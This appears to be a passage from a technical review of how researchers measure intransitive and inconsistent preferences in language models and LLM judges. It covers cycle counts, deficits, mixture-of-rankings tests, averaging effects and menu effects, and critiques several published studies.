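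Position bias can raise the score. The paper's published algorithm queries each pair in one order, with the lower-numbered item first. A model that always picked the first item would therefore prefer every lower-numbered item to every higher-numbered one and get a perfect score. If the experimenter shuffled the order separately for each pair, the same model's preferences among the items would be random, and it would score about 12%. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B had one of the best transitivity scores on summaries, 95%, but kept its choice in only 60% of pairs when the summaries swapped places.

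### How large are the violations?

A cycle made of 51–49 majorities counts the same as one made of 95–5 majorities in all the measures so far. The strong-transitivity deficit of Chawla and colleagues does depend on the size of the majorities. They sort the items by Borda score and take each triad in that order, with i the highest item, j the middle one and k the lowest. The deficit is the average amount by which the probability of choosing i over k falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires:

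D = average over all triads of max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 )

In the six-item table, the Borda order is B (0.69), C (0.65), D (0.62), A (0.57), E (0.28), F (0.19). For the triad B–C–D, the larger of the probabilities of picking B over C and C over D is 0.80, but the model picks B over D only 30% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.50. The triads B–C–A, C–D–A and A–E–F have shortfalls of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05. The other sixteen triads have no shortfall, so the average over all 20, the measure D, is 1.20/20 = 0.06.

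Only one of these four triads is a cycle. Bob's thesis adviser has choice probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70%, which give a deficit of 0.20 but no cycle. A deficit is therefore not a rate of circular choices, and the two can't go in the same column of a table.

The result also depends heavily on the order within each triad. A beats every other item, but so narrowly that it ranks only fourth by Borda score. In the triad of A, B and E, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats E 95% of the time, and A beats E 55% of the time. Ordered by majorities, as A–B–E, the triad has a shortfall of 0.40, because A beats E less often than B does. In Borda order, as B–A–E, it has none, because the first item now beats the last 95% of the time, the highest probability of the three. Sorting every triad by its majorities, except the circular one, which stays in Borda order, leaves 13 triads with a shortfall and raises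 the average from 0.06 to 0.165.

Chance also inflates the deficit. A shortfall can't be negative, so sampling errors in different triads don't cancel out, and even a language model whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly will show some deficit in a finite number of runs. Chawla and colleagues correct for this by simulation. They fit a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two options' Borda scores, requiring only that the curve never falls as the gap grows. They use the curve to simulate 1,000 tables with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real one, and subtract their average deficit from the observed deficit.

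They did this separately for eight combinations of wording and order and took the median. The excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on the populations of US cities to 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas. Both are statistically significant, but the first is only 0.02 percentage points.

### The fewest reversals

Another measure is the smallest number of choices that must be reversed to remove every cycle. Graph theorists call the smallest such set of arrows a *minimum feedback arc set*. In the six-item table, reversing one of the 15 choices is enough. Any of the three arrows between B, C and D would work, and D over B is the natural candidate because it has the smallest majority.

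The smallest number of choices that must be reversed to make all the choices transitive can be very different from the number of circular triads. Suppose a model's choices among 50 items all follow one ranking, except that it picks the last item over the first. That choice creates 48 circular triads, one with each of the items in between, and reversing it removes them all.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used this measure for preferences among numbers, cities and names. When the answers to all prompts were combined, 17% of the arrows between numbers needed reversing, compared with 9% for cities and 7% for names. These figures come from a fast approximation, so the true minimums may be lower but not higher.

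An exact answer is often impractical to compute. As *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011) notes, Alon proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a result, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. A computer can try all 720 rankings of six items, but 50 items have about 3 × 10^64 rankings, which is too many to try.

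The share of reversed arrows expected by chance rises with the number of items. The share can never exceed half, because either a ranking or its exact opposite agrees with at least half of the choices. If a model chose by coin flip, 8% of its arrows would have to be reversed on average with three items, and close to 50% with a very large number. *Bouba Beats Kiki* therefore also computes the measure for 50 random graphs over the same pairs.

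### Why published rates don't compare

The measures can give different results when a pair is tied. Suppose that D and B had each won 10 of their 20 runs in the six-item table. The majority graph would have no arrow between them, so the cycle would be gone. Liu and colleagues' algorithm gives a tie to the lower-numbered item, so the cycle would be gone only if B had the lower number. The choices would still violate weak stochastic transitivity, because D would beat B at least half the time and B beats C, yet D beats C in only 5 runs out of 20. Such ties aren't rare, since a model with no preference produces an exact 10–10 tie in 18% of pairs.

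Allowing ties also changes the maximum number of inconsistent triads. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that four items can have at most two inconsistent triads without ties, but four with them. For example, all four triads are inconsistent if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. In each triad, one item beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first and third tie, so the triad is inconsistent without being circular. The usual ζ doesn't apply to data with ties.

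The number of runs can matter even more. Suppose a model has no circular preferences and follows one ranking, but picks the lower-ranked item of any pair with probability 0.2 in each run. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formulas imply that the expected share of circular triads is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an arrow points the right way. This share is 16% with one run per pair. If the experimenter takes the majority of several runs, it falls to 9% with 3 runs, about 1% with 11 runs, and 0.1% with 21 runs.

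The choice of triads is harder to spot, because it is often a choice of which triads to count in the denominator. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models judge long answers and looked for cycles among three answers to the same question. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Each verdict is the majority of three runs at temperature 0. At that setting a model mostly repeats itself, so taking the majority removes far fewer errors than it would at temperature 1.

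Jahan and colleagues class some triples as "not testable". In their example, the judge picks B over both A and C, so the triple is transitive whichever way the remaining comparison goes. Leaving such triples out of the denominator raises the violation rate. If only triples whose first two comparisons form a chain are counted, two thirds of the transitive triples drop out on average, and a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50% instead of 25%. In that case, the three published rates correspond to only 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

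The paper doesn't report which denominator it used or how many triples it tested. Without the number of triples, it is also hard to compare the models. With 100 triples, for example, the rates for Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 would each have a standard error above 3 percentage points, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) reports intransitivity in 10.8% of "samples" for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. The samples come from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers to each prompt. The paper counts a violation whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Its main experiments allow the judge to declare a tie. If this test did too, a tie between A and C would count as a violation without being a cycle.

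They don't define a sample either. It could be a triad, for which coin flips would give a rate of 25%, or a triad where the model has already chosen A over B and B over C, for which they would give 50%. It could also be a prompt with all four of its answers, in which case coin flips would produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. Four answers form four triads, at most two of them circular, so if 7.6% of prompts had a cycle, only 1.9% to 3.8% of triads would be circular, ignoring ties. Depending on the denominators, GPT-4o could therefore have a higher rate of circular triads than Llama 3 70B, even though its reported figure is lower (4.7% versus 7.6%). The two studies also used different answers, so the models couldn't be compared fairly even if the denominators matched.

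*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) shows how much the measured rate depends on whether documents or triads are counted. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which makes 56 triads per document. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. But one circular triad is only 1.8% of a document's triads, so if every affected document had just one, less than 1% of all triads would be circular.

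For one document, however, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triads (30.4%) were circular. The maximum is 20, so ζ for that document is only 0.15. Coin flips would produce 14 circular triads on average, so the judge's choices on this document were no more consistent than chance, which an average over all 30 documents would hide.

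## Does the result depend on how items and answers are grouped?

Building a ranking requires deciding which items to compare and which answers to average. Wasson and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether these decisions matter, because they analysed each small set of choices separately and then analysed the averages.

The seven moral principles in the study are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each severity group has one description of a violation per principle, so each of the 60 sets (five models × six groups × two orders) contains 21 choice probabilities, one for each pair of descriptions. The models are Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

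### Three tests of a set of choices

A set passes the *majority test* if there is one ranking of the seven descriptions that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. This is the same as weak stochastic transitivity. The *nine-in-ten test* requires the model to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. A set passes the *mixture test* if the model could have produced its choice probabilities by drawing a ranking at random from some mix of rankings for each question and following it.

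Transitivity tests with similar names can have different requirements. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of them. One of their conditions, "high-certain transitivity", also uses a 90% threshold. But as written, the formula restricts a triad only when two of its choices both reach 90%, so a cycle of three 60–40 majorities satisfies it. The same cycle fails both of Wasson and colleagues' single-ranking tests.

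In the mixture test, each ranking has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of choosing x over y, or p(xy) for short, is the total weight of the rankings that place x above y. It follows that any three items must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

p(xy) + p(yz) − p(xz) ≤ 1

This is because each of these probabilities is 0 or 1 for a single ranking. If the ranking places x above y and y above z, it must also place x above z, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the first two statements is true, the left side is at most 1. If neither is true, z is above y and y is above x, so the left side is 0. Since the left side is at most 1 for every ranking, it is also at most 1 for any weighted average of rankings.

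The adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest her classroom has probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The first two minus the third give 1, so she passes the mixture test even though her majority choices form a cycle. Bob's adviser has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which give 1.1, so he fails the mixture test even though his majority choices are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues note that if he were also choosing the nearest place, he would have to pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. Passing either the majority test or the mixture test therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

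In the six-item table, the shares for B, C and D give 0.80 + 0.75 − 0.30 = 1.25. Any mix of rankings would give at most 1, so none produces exactly those shares. But with only 20 runs per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so chance could explain the excess.

### The linear ordering polytope

The mixture test can also be described geometrically, by treating each set of choice probabilities as a point with one coordinate per pair of items. For three items, the possible points fill a cube. Six of its eight corners are rankings and the other two are cycles. Cutting off the two cyclic corners leaves all mixtures of rankings. These fill two thirds of the cube, while the points that pass the majority test fill three quarters.

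Mathematicians call this shape the *linear ordering polytope*. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) defines it for any number of items as the set of all weighted averages of rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) traces a psychological interpretation of it to Block and Marschak (1960). In this interpretation, each item has a utility that fluctuates at random, and the item with the higher utility at the moment of choice wins. The polytope consists of exactly the choice probabilities that can arise in this way. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models have this form, so neither can exactly reproduce a set of choices that fails the mixture test.

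For up to five items, the triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely (together with the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1). Larger sets have to meet further conditions, and *Extended Formulations* reports doubts that a manageable full list exists for every number of items. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by working from the corners. Seven items have 5,040 possible rankings, and their program searched for weights on these rankings that reproduce all 21 choice probabilities. (If any mix works, there is one that uses at most 22 rankings.)

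The program needs a numerical tolerance to allow for rounding, but the paper has a placeholder where the value should be. The value could matter for very decisive models. Probabilities of 0.9999, 0.9999 and 0.9990 give 1.0008 in the triangle inequality, which fails under a tolerance of one in a million but passes under one in a thousand. A looser tolerance can only add passes. Wasson and colleagues have published the 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone can check how much the count depends on the tolerance.

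### How many sets pass?

| Model | Majority test | Nine-in-ten test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **36 of 60** | **8** | **13** |

All 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the majority test, so the 24 sets with a cycle all failed the mixture test, unlike the adviser's choices. A model that switched between rankings from one answer to the next could not have produced any of these 24 sets exactly. This is probably the study's most informative result, although the paper doesn't state it explicitly.

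The other 23 failures on the mixture test are harder to interpret because those sets contain no cycle. The majority choices in each set follow a ranking, but the sizes of the majorities don't fit a mix of rankings. Some of these failures may be tiny. Llama 4's only set to pass the nine-in-ten test failed the mixture test, as did at least two of the GPT-5.2 sets that passed the nine-in-ten test. When a model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, the left side of the triangle inequality can't exceed 1.1, which is 0.1 above the limit. A pass-or-fail count doesn't distinguish an excess that small from a cycle.

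A model with no preferences passes the mixture test, because an equal mix of all rankings gives 0.5 for every pair. No triad can violate the triangle inequality if its probabilities all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so anything that moves probabilities toward 0.5, such as a higher temperature, makes the test easier to pass. For example, probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.55 at temperature 1 fail, because 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.55 = 1.05, which is above the limit of 1. At temperature 2 they become 0.67, 0.67 and 0.53, which give 0.81 and pass. The majority test gives the same result at both temperatures, because temperature doesn't change which option in a pair is more likely.

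### Do the cycles gather in certain severity groups?

The next table shows where Wasson and colleagues found cycles. "Original" and "swapped" are the two orders of presentation, and a dash means the model passed the majority test in both.

| Severity group | Llama 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok | Sets with a cycle (of 10) | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | both | – | swapped | – | – | 3 | 4 |
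| 2 | both | both | original | both | original | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | swapped | – | both | – | swapped | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | both | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | both | 2 | 6 |
| 6 (least severe) | swapped | – | both | original | original | 5 | 11 |

The second group stands out, with a cycle in 8 of its 10 sets and at least one from every model. If the 24 failures had been spread across the 60 sets at random, some group would have had eight or more only about 4% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because two sets that differ only in order tend to fail together. Still, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each fail in both orders in this group, and all four failures involve the same three descriptions, so they look more like an effect of those descriptions than chance.

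Counting circular triads gives a different result. The sixth group has the most, 11 compared with 9 in the second, because Llama 4 produced five of the 11 in a single set. Only 39 of the 2,100 triads in the 60 sets (1.9%) are circular.

There is no trend with severity, but the design could hardly have shown one. The groups overlap a lot in how wrong human raters judged the descriptions to be on a five-point scale. The average rating falls by about 1.2 points from the first group to the last, but ratings within the third group alone range from 2.0, for an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, to 3.4, for a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Each group also has only one description per principle, so an unusual result in one group may be due to a few particular descriptions rather than the severity of the wrongs.

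### What happens when the order is swapped?

Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the circular triads in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. In two of the other four, the model repeated the same cycle in both orders. The remaining two, both from GPT-5.2, were the only combinations that gave the same complete ranking in both orders. The swap also changed the result of the majority test in 8 of the 30 combinations and that of the mixture test in 5.

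The figure of 26 includes both very small and very large changes. In 14 combinations, the model passed the majority test in both orders, so the two rankings can be compared pair by pair. In the nine combinations from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the two rankings disagree on 0 to 3 of the 21 pairs. In the five from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, they disagree on 17 to 20. For example, Gemini's two rankings for the fifth group are almost the reverse of each other, with physical care first and loyalty last in one and the opposite in the other.

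The paper reports the reversals as an effect of order, which may well be right. A model that picked by position in nearly every pair would produce reversals like these, but so would failing to switch the labels back after swapping the descriptions for those three models. The split between the models is so clean that this explanation seems worth checking against the published token probabilities.

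### Averaging can create agreement

Studies of models' moral choices often average over items and orders before testing. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the four models that passed the majority test also passed the mixture test. Llama 4 failed both, and no model passed the nine-in-ten test. Gemini passed the mixture test on the average even though it had failed that test in all 12 of its sets.

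The mixture test makes this kind of result easy to get, because averaging sets that all pass the test always gives another set that passes. Each passing set is a weighted average of rankings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Averaging the sets averages each ranking's weights, and the new weights are also never negative and add up to 1. In geometric terms, the polytope is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

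Averaging choices across the two item orders can turn failures into a pass, however. A model might always pick x over y, y over z and z over x in one order, and make the opposite choices in the other. Both sets of choices are pure cycles and fail as badly as possible, but their average is 0.5 for every pair, which passes.

Passing the test on averaged data is therefore weak evidence, but failing it is quite strong evidence because at least one of the original sets must also fail. Gemini's rankings nearly reverse when the order changes, which probably explains much of its result. Averaging reversed choices over the two orders pulls the probabilities toward 0.5, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy.

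The majority test lacks this one-way protection, and averaging can create a cycle that none of the original sets contains. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three items:

| | p(xy) | p(yz) | p(xz) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | x over y over z |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | y over z over x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | x over y, y over z, z over x |

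Each set follows a ranking, but their average is a cycle. The average also passes the mixture test, even though the second set fails it. In the triangle inequality, the second set gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.1, while the average gives 0.85.

Something similar happened with Llama 4. Its individual sets had at most 5 circular triads, and about one on average. The averaged set has 11, which is more than coin flips would produce on average. Anyone who saw only the averaged data would conclude that Llama 4 had no moral ranking, although it followed one in four of its 12 sets.

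### Whose ranking does the average show?

The averaged rankings of the four models that passed are nearly the same. All four rank violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same full ranking, from worst to least bad: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty. Most people in an earlier study of human moral judgment also put physical care first and loyalty last. These similarities may not mean that the models share a moral hierarchy with each other or with us.

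Wasson and colleagues reject this reading because the hierarchy disappears in individual sets. They write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' sets. Their results table confirms this for DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both orders for the fourth severity group. The objection also holds for Gemini, whose averaged ranking appears in none of its 12 sets.

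A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the acts described for some principles seem worse to people than those described for others. Averaged over the six groups, human ratings of wrongness put physical care and sanctity at the top and authority and loyalty at the bottom, in the same order as GPT-5.2 and Gemini. A model that could tell roughly how bad each act would seem to people would produce much the same ranking without giving priority to any principle. The paper acknowledges that severity and principle are confounded.

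Averaging over the two orders can't create or hide a cycle if a model favours the first position by the same log-odds in every pair, because the preferred item always stays ahead. Averaging over severity groups is harder to defend, because the 12 numbers then describe different acts. For example, the physical-care item is a boy setting traps for stray cats in one group and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler in another, and a consistent judge need not treat them alike.

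The same caution applies to research on people. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many participants. Only 12 fell outside the linear ordering polytope, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce. But pooling across people makes the mixture test easier to pass, for the reason just given, so we can't infer from this result how many participants were consistent. Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. Regenwetter and colleagues note that a group's majority choices can match an intransitive theory perfectly even if no member chose as the theory predicts.

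### Two tasks in one option

Experimenters can also regroup the items inside the question, for example by bundling two items into a single option. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two sequences of two tasks each. The twelve tasks included writing a poem, designing a deep-sea creature, planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants, and doing nothing. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the single tasks and to the bundles, then checked whether each bundle's score equaled the sum of its tasks' scores.

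The result depends on the choice of zero point, because adding 1 to every single-task score raises every sum of two scores by 2. The experimenter set the score of doing nothing to 0, which makes the sums meaningful if doing nothing is neutral.

The summed task scores were clearly correlated with the bundle scores, but far from identical to them. The oddest result came from Haiku 4.5, where doing nothing scored below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If scores added up, two tasks that each scored above doing nothing would also score above it together. The reversal could be sensible, since two tasks are more work than one, but it means that a ranking of single tasks can't be relied on to predict choices between bundles. The evidence is thin, because only two models were tested and they never had to carry out the tasks they picked.

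### A third option

Adding an option to a pair can also change the result. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the condition that an extra option doesn't change the odds between the original two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition when extended to larger menus in the usual way, with each item's probability of being chosen proportional to e^s. The odds between x and y are then e^(s(x) − s(y)), regardless of the other options.

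A model can violate this condition without being inconsistent. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, so the odds are 2 to 1. If she could choose from all three places, each would be the nearest on one day out of three, and the odds would drop to 1 to 1. Her rankings would be the same, but she would go to the coffee shop on one of the two days when she would otherwise have gone to the alumni centre.

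Similar options compete in the same way. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model called Jev by adding one option to a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. When the added option resembled the wrong answer, it took probability from the wrong answer and raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.099, enough to raise a 50% probability to 52.5%. Among questions from bank customers, an ordinary extra option changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, while a near-copy of an existing option changed it in 15% of all cases and 31% of contested ones.

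Longer menus can have much larger effects. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) examined a decision encoder, a model that processes all the options in one pass. Each doubling of the number of options multiplied the odds of the right answer over its strongest rival by 2.2 to 7.9 in the fine-tuned version and by 1.3 to 1.7 in the base version. Predictions of the right answer's probability on a full menu, based on the pairwise choices, were off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. Both experiments used questions with a right answer, so the effects may differ for preferences.

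When language models write out a ranking, the order also depends on which options are included. Zhao and colleagues also removed one of the four exam answers that their models had ranked and asked for a new ranking. When they removed a random wrong answer, the rankings of the remaining three were 66% to 81% similar to before. When they removed the right answer, similarity fell to between 50% and 66%. That drop would make sense if the models could reliably identify the right answer but had little basis for ranking the wrong ones. Removing an answer also moves the later ones up the list, though, so the change in position may explain some of the difference.

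In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay directly compared menu effects with intransitivity, using film recommendations from four small open models. Transitivity failed in 5% to 13% of tests and independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59%. In 37% to 65% of tests, the models also violated a condition named after the economist Amartya Sen, which requires that an item chosen from a menu still be chosen when other items are removed.

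Upadhyay concludes that the models handle pairs much more consistently than menus. Part of the gap probably comes from the tests. A model that chose at random would produce a circular triad 25% of the time, but it would break Sen's condition 50% of the time when a menu shrinks from three items to two, and 75% of the time when it shrinks from five to four. The models still did better on transitivity relative to these baselines, but the gap is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

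### Documents judged in batches

Search systems often have a language model judge several documents at once, since comparing every pair would take too many model calls. The model's judgment of a document can then depend on which others are in its batch. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, give the example of a query about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage explaining that unchecked sea urchins destroy kelp looks irrelevant by itself but becomes relevant next to one explaining that otters eat urchins.

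An experiment to measure the size of this effect had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge one relevant document per query 30 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the batch stayed the same. In the second, its order was shuffled, and in the third, the other documents were also replaced. The table gives the variance of the verdicts in each condition, averaged over queries.

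| Condition | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, same order | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Same documents, shuffled order | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| New documents, shuffled order | 0.083 | 0.113 |

For this model, at least, the order of documents in a batch mattered more than which other documents were included. With two documents per batch, most of the variance appeared even when the batch was unchanged. Shuffling the order accounted for about 16% of the total, and the choice of other documents for about 9%. With ten documents, the share due to order rose to 36%, while the other share stayed at 9%. Huang and colleagues call these shares a heuristic because the sources of variance aren't fully independent.

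Their remedy is to judge each document in many random batches and rank the documents by how often the model finds them relevant. With 100 batches per query, this improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 15% to 25% over the baselines on a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. Averaging works well here because the goal is to measure how relevant a document seems on average across many contexts. Because each document gets a single number, the resulting ranking can't contain cycles, so their absence is no evidence that the individual judgments were consistent.

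## Are the cycles noise around one ranking, or signs of several rankings?

A cycle in a model's majority graph can have different causes. The model may follow one ranking unreliably, so that its majority choice on some close pairs contradicts that ranking. It may follow different rankings in different runs. Or its choices may be circular, for instance because it weighs different features of the items in different pairs. These explanations predict different choice probabilities.

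| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with independent noise of the same kind for every item | Cycles disappear with enough runs, and strong stochastic transitivity holds |
| Several rankings, used in the same proportions for every pair | Cycles can persist, but the three choice probabilities around a circular triad average at most 2/3 |
| Circular choices | No limit on the probabilities |

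The two-thirds limit is the triangle inequality in another form. Since p(zx) = 1 − p(xz), the inequality requires p(xy) + p(yz) + p(zx) to be at most 2.

### The case for a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case for a single ranking. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) summarizes their argument that models' choices fit a utility function, stay stable over repeated runs and are transitive, and that larger models are more coherent.

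Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, using outcomes from four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. For each of the 28 combinations of model and domain, they fitted one utility per outcome and used the fit to predict held-out choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across combinations. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well, and report that the choices also passed transitivity checks.

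This accuracy is impressive as prediction but weak evidence against cycles. In the six-item table, the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F agrees with 14 of the 15 majorities, or 93%, yet the table contains a cycle. If 5.6% of a model's majorities contradicted a ranking at random, about 5.3% of its triads would be circular, or roughly 1,000 triads with 50 outcomes. The same accuracy could also occur with no circular triads, if the wrong predictions are all close pairs that the fit put in the wrong order.

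The accuracy of a single ranking is even weaker evidence about whether there are several rankings. Suppose a model follows one ranking in 60% of its runs and the exact opposite in the other 40%. The first ranking then predicts the majority choice with 100% accuracy. You can detect the second ranking only by looking at the choice probabilities, not just at which item wins.

A utility function that fits a model's choices well may also predict little of its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a win would fund an outcome it ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, they preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

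### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

The 2026 benchmark of 20 models on gambles had a smaller predecessor. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are old models now. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. There were five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities. Each model answered every question with ten random seeds and in both orders, so there were 20 answers per pair and 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format. (The appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice, so one run may be a copy of another.)

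The team compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings with a model that allows any choice probabilities. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, and counted a factor below about 1/3 as substantial evidence against transitivity. By this standard, weak stochastic transitivity failed in only one of the 300 combinations, and the mixture failed in ten. Seven of these 11 failures came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model (one not trained for chat). Although the mixture failed more often, it was the best of the models in most cases.

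Indifference would also produce that result, so it isn't clear support for several rankings. With five gambles, the mixture allows about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12%. Because the mixture is stricter, data that fit it can support it more strongly, with a Bayes factor of up to about 20. Choice probabilities of 50% lie well inside the region the mixture allows, so a model that chose at random would produce a Bayes factor of nearly 20. The same random choices would be inconclusive about weak stochastic transitivity.

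A model that always picked the first gamble would do just as well, because combining the two orders would turn its answers into exact 10–10 ties. The base models, which can barely follow the instructions and had to answer with a single token, favoured the mixture most consistently. So the study gives some evidence that clear violations were rare, but little that these models had preferences at all, whether from one ranking or several.

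### Better versions and dollar values

Critics of the single-utility view have mostly used different questions. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step ladder from worst to best, and 100 ladders were kept after an audit with another model as judge. The researchers then paired every step with each of 30 fixed statements and ran each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If a model prefers A to B, and a better version of A to A, it should also prefer the better version to B. The win rate against a fixed statement should therefore never fall from one step to the next better one.

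It often did fall. The next table gives the share of the 3,000 win-rate curves per model that never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was also one of Zhou and Ackerman's models, and a single utility predicted 94% of its held-out choices. The results differ partly because the ladder test is much stricter. One dip anywhere in seven steps fails the whole curve, even a dip from 0.9 to 0.8, which violates strong stochastic transitivity but leaves the majority choice unchanged. The test can also be lenient, because a flat curve passes even if the model rejected every version of the outcome.

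Several rankings would not easily explain these failures either. Suppose a model mixes several rankings, each of which puts better versions of an outcome above worse ones. Any ranking that places the worse version above the comparison statement must also place the better version above it, so the better version's win rate can't be lower, no matter how many rankings there are or how often the model uses each. A mixture could produce a fall only if some of its rankings ordered the versions differently. But the runs were at temperature 0, where a small change in wording can flip a close choice completely, so some of the falls may be noise.

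Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for prices instead of choices. They gave the models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

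If a model values one flight at $400 and another at $300, and both have the same listed price, it should put the difference between them at $100. If its average answer is $40 when asked for the difference directly, no set of dollar values reproduces all three answers. Ford and colleagues found the set of values that best fit the average answers, but large disagreements remained that more runs would not remove, particularly between the two kinds of questions.

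This shows that the answers don't fit one dollar scale, but the models' choices need not be circular, since someone who overstates every difference can still rank all the flights consistently. Switching between several sets of values wouldn't explain the mismatch either. If a model drew one set at random for each answer, with fixed odds, its average answers would match the average of those sets, which is itself a set of dollar values. The results of Ajayi and colleagues and Ford and colleagues therefore suggest that the question changes what the model values, which neither simple explanation allows for.

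### Do scale and reasoning help?

Reasoning helped at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and it helped more than size did. The smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a similar result from Tak and colleagues, who found that models widely violated standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but complied much better when they used more reasoning tokens. By contrast, the older models that Liu and colleagues tested became less transitive in 29 of 30 cases when they wrote out their reasoning. This may be because the newer models were trained to reason, whereas the older ones only followed an instruction to think first, but no study has tested this directly. Part of the gain on the ladders may also come from more decisive answers, which produce more flat curves.

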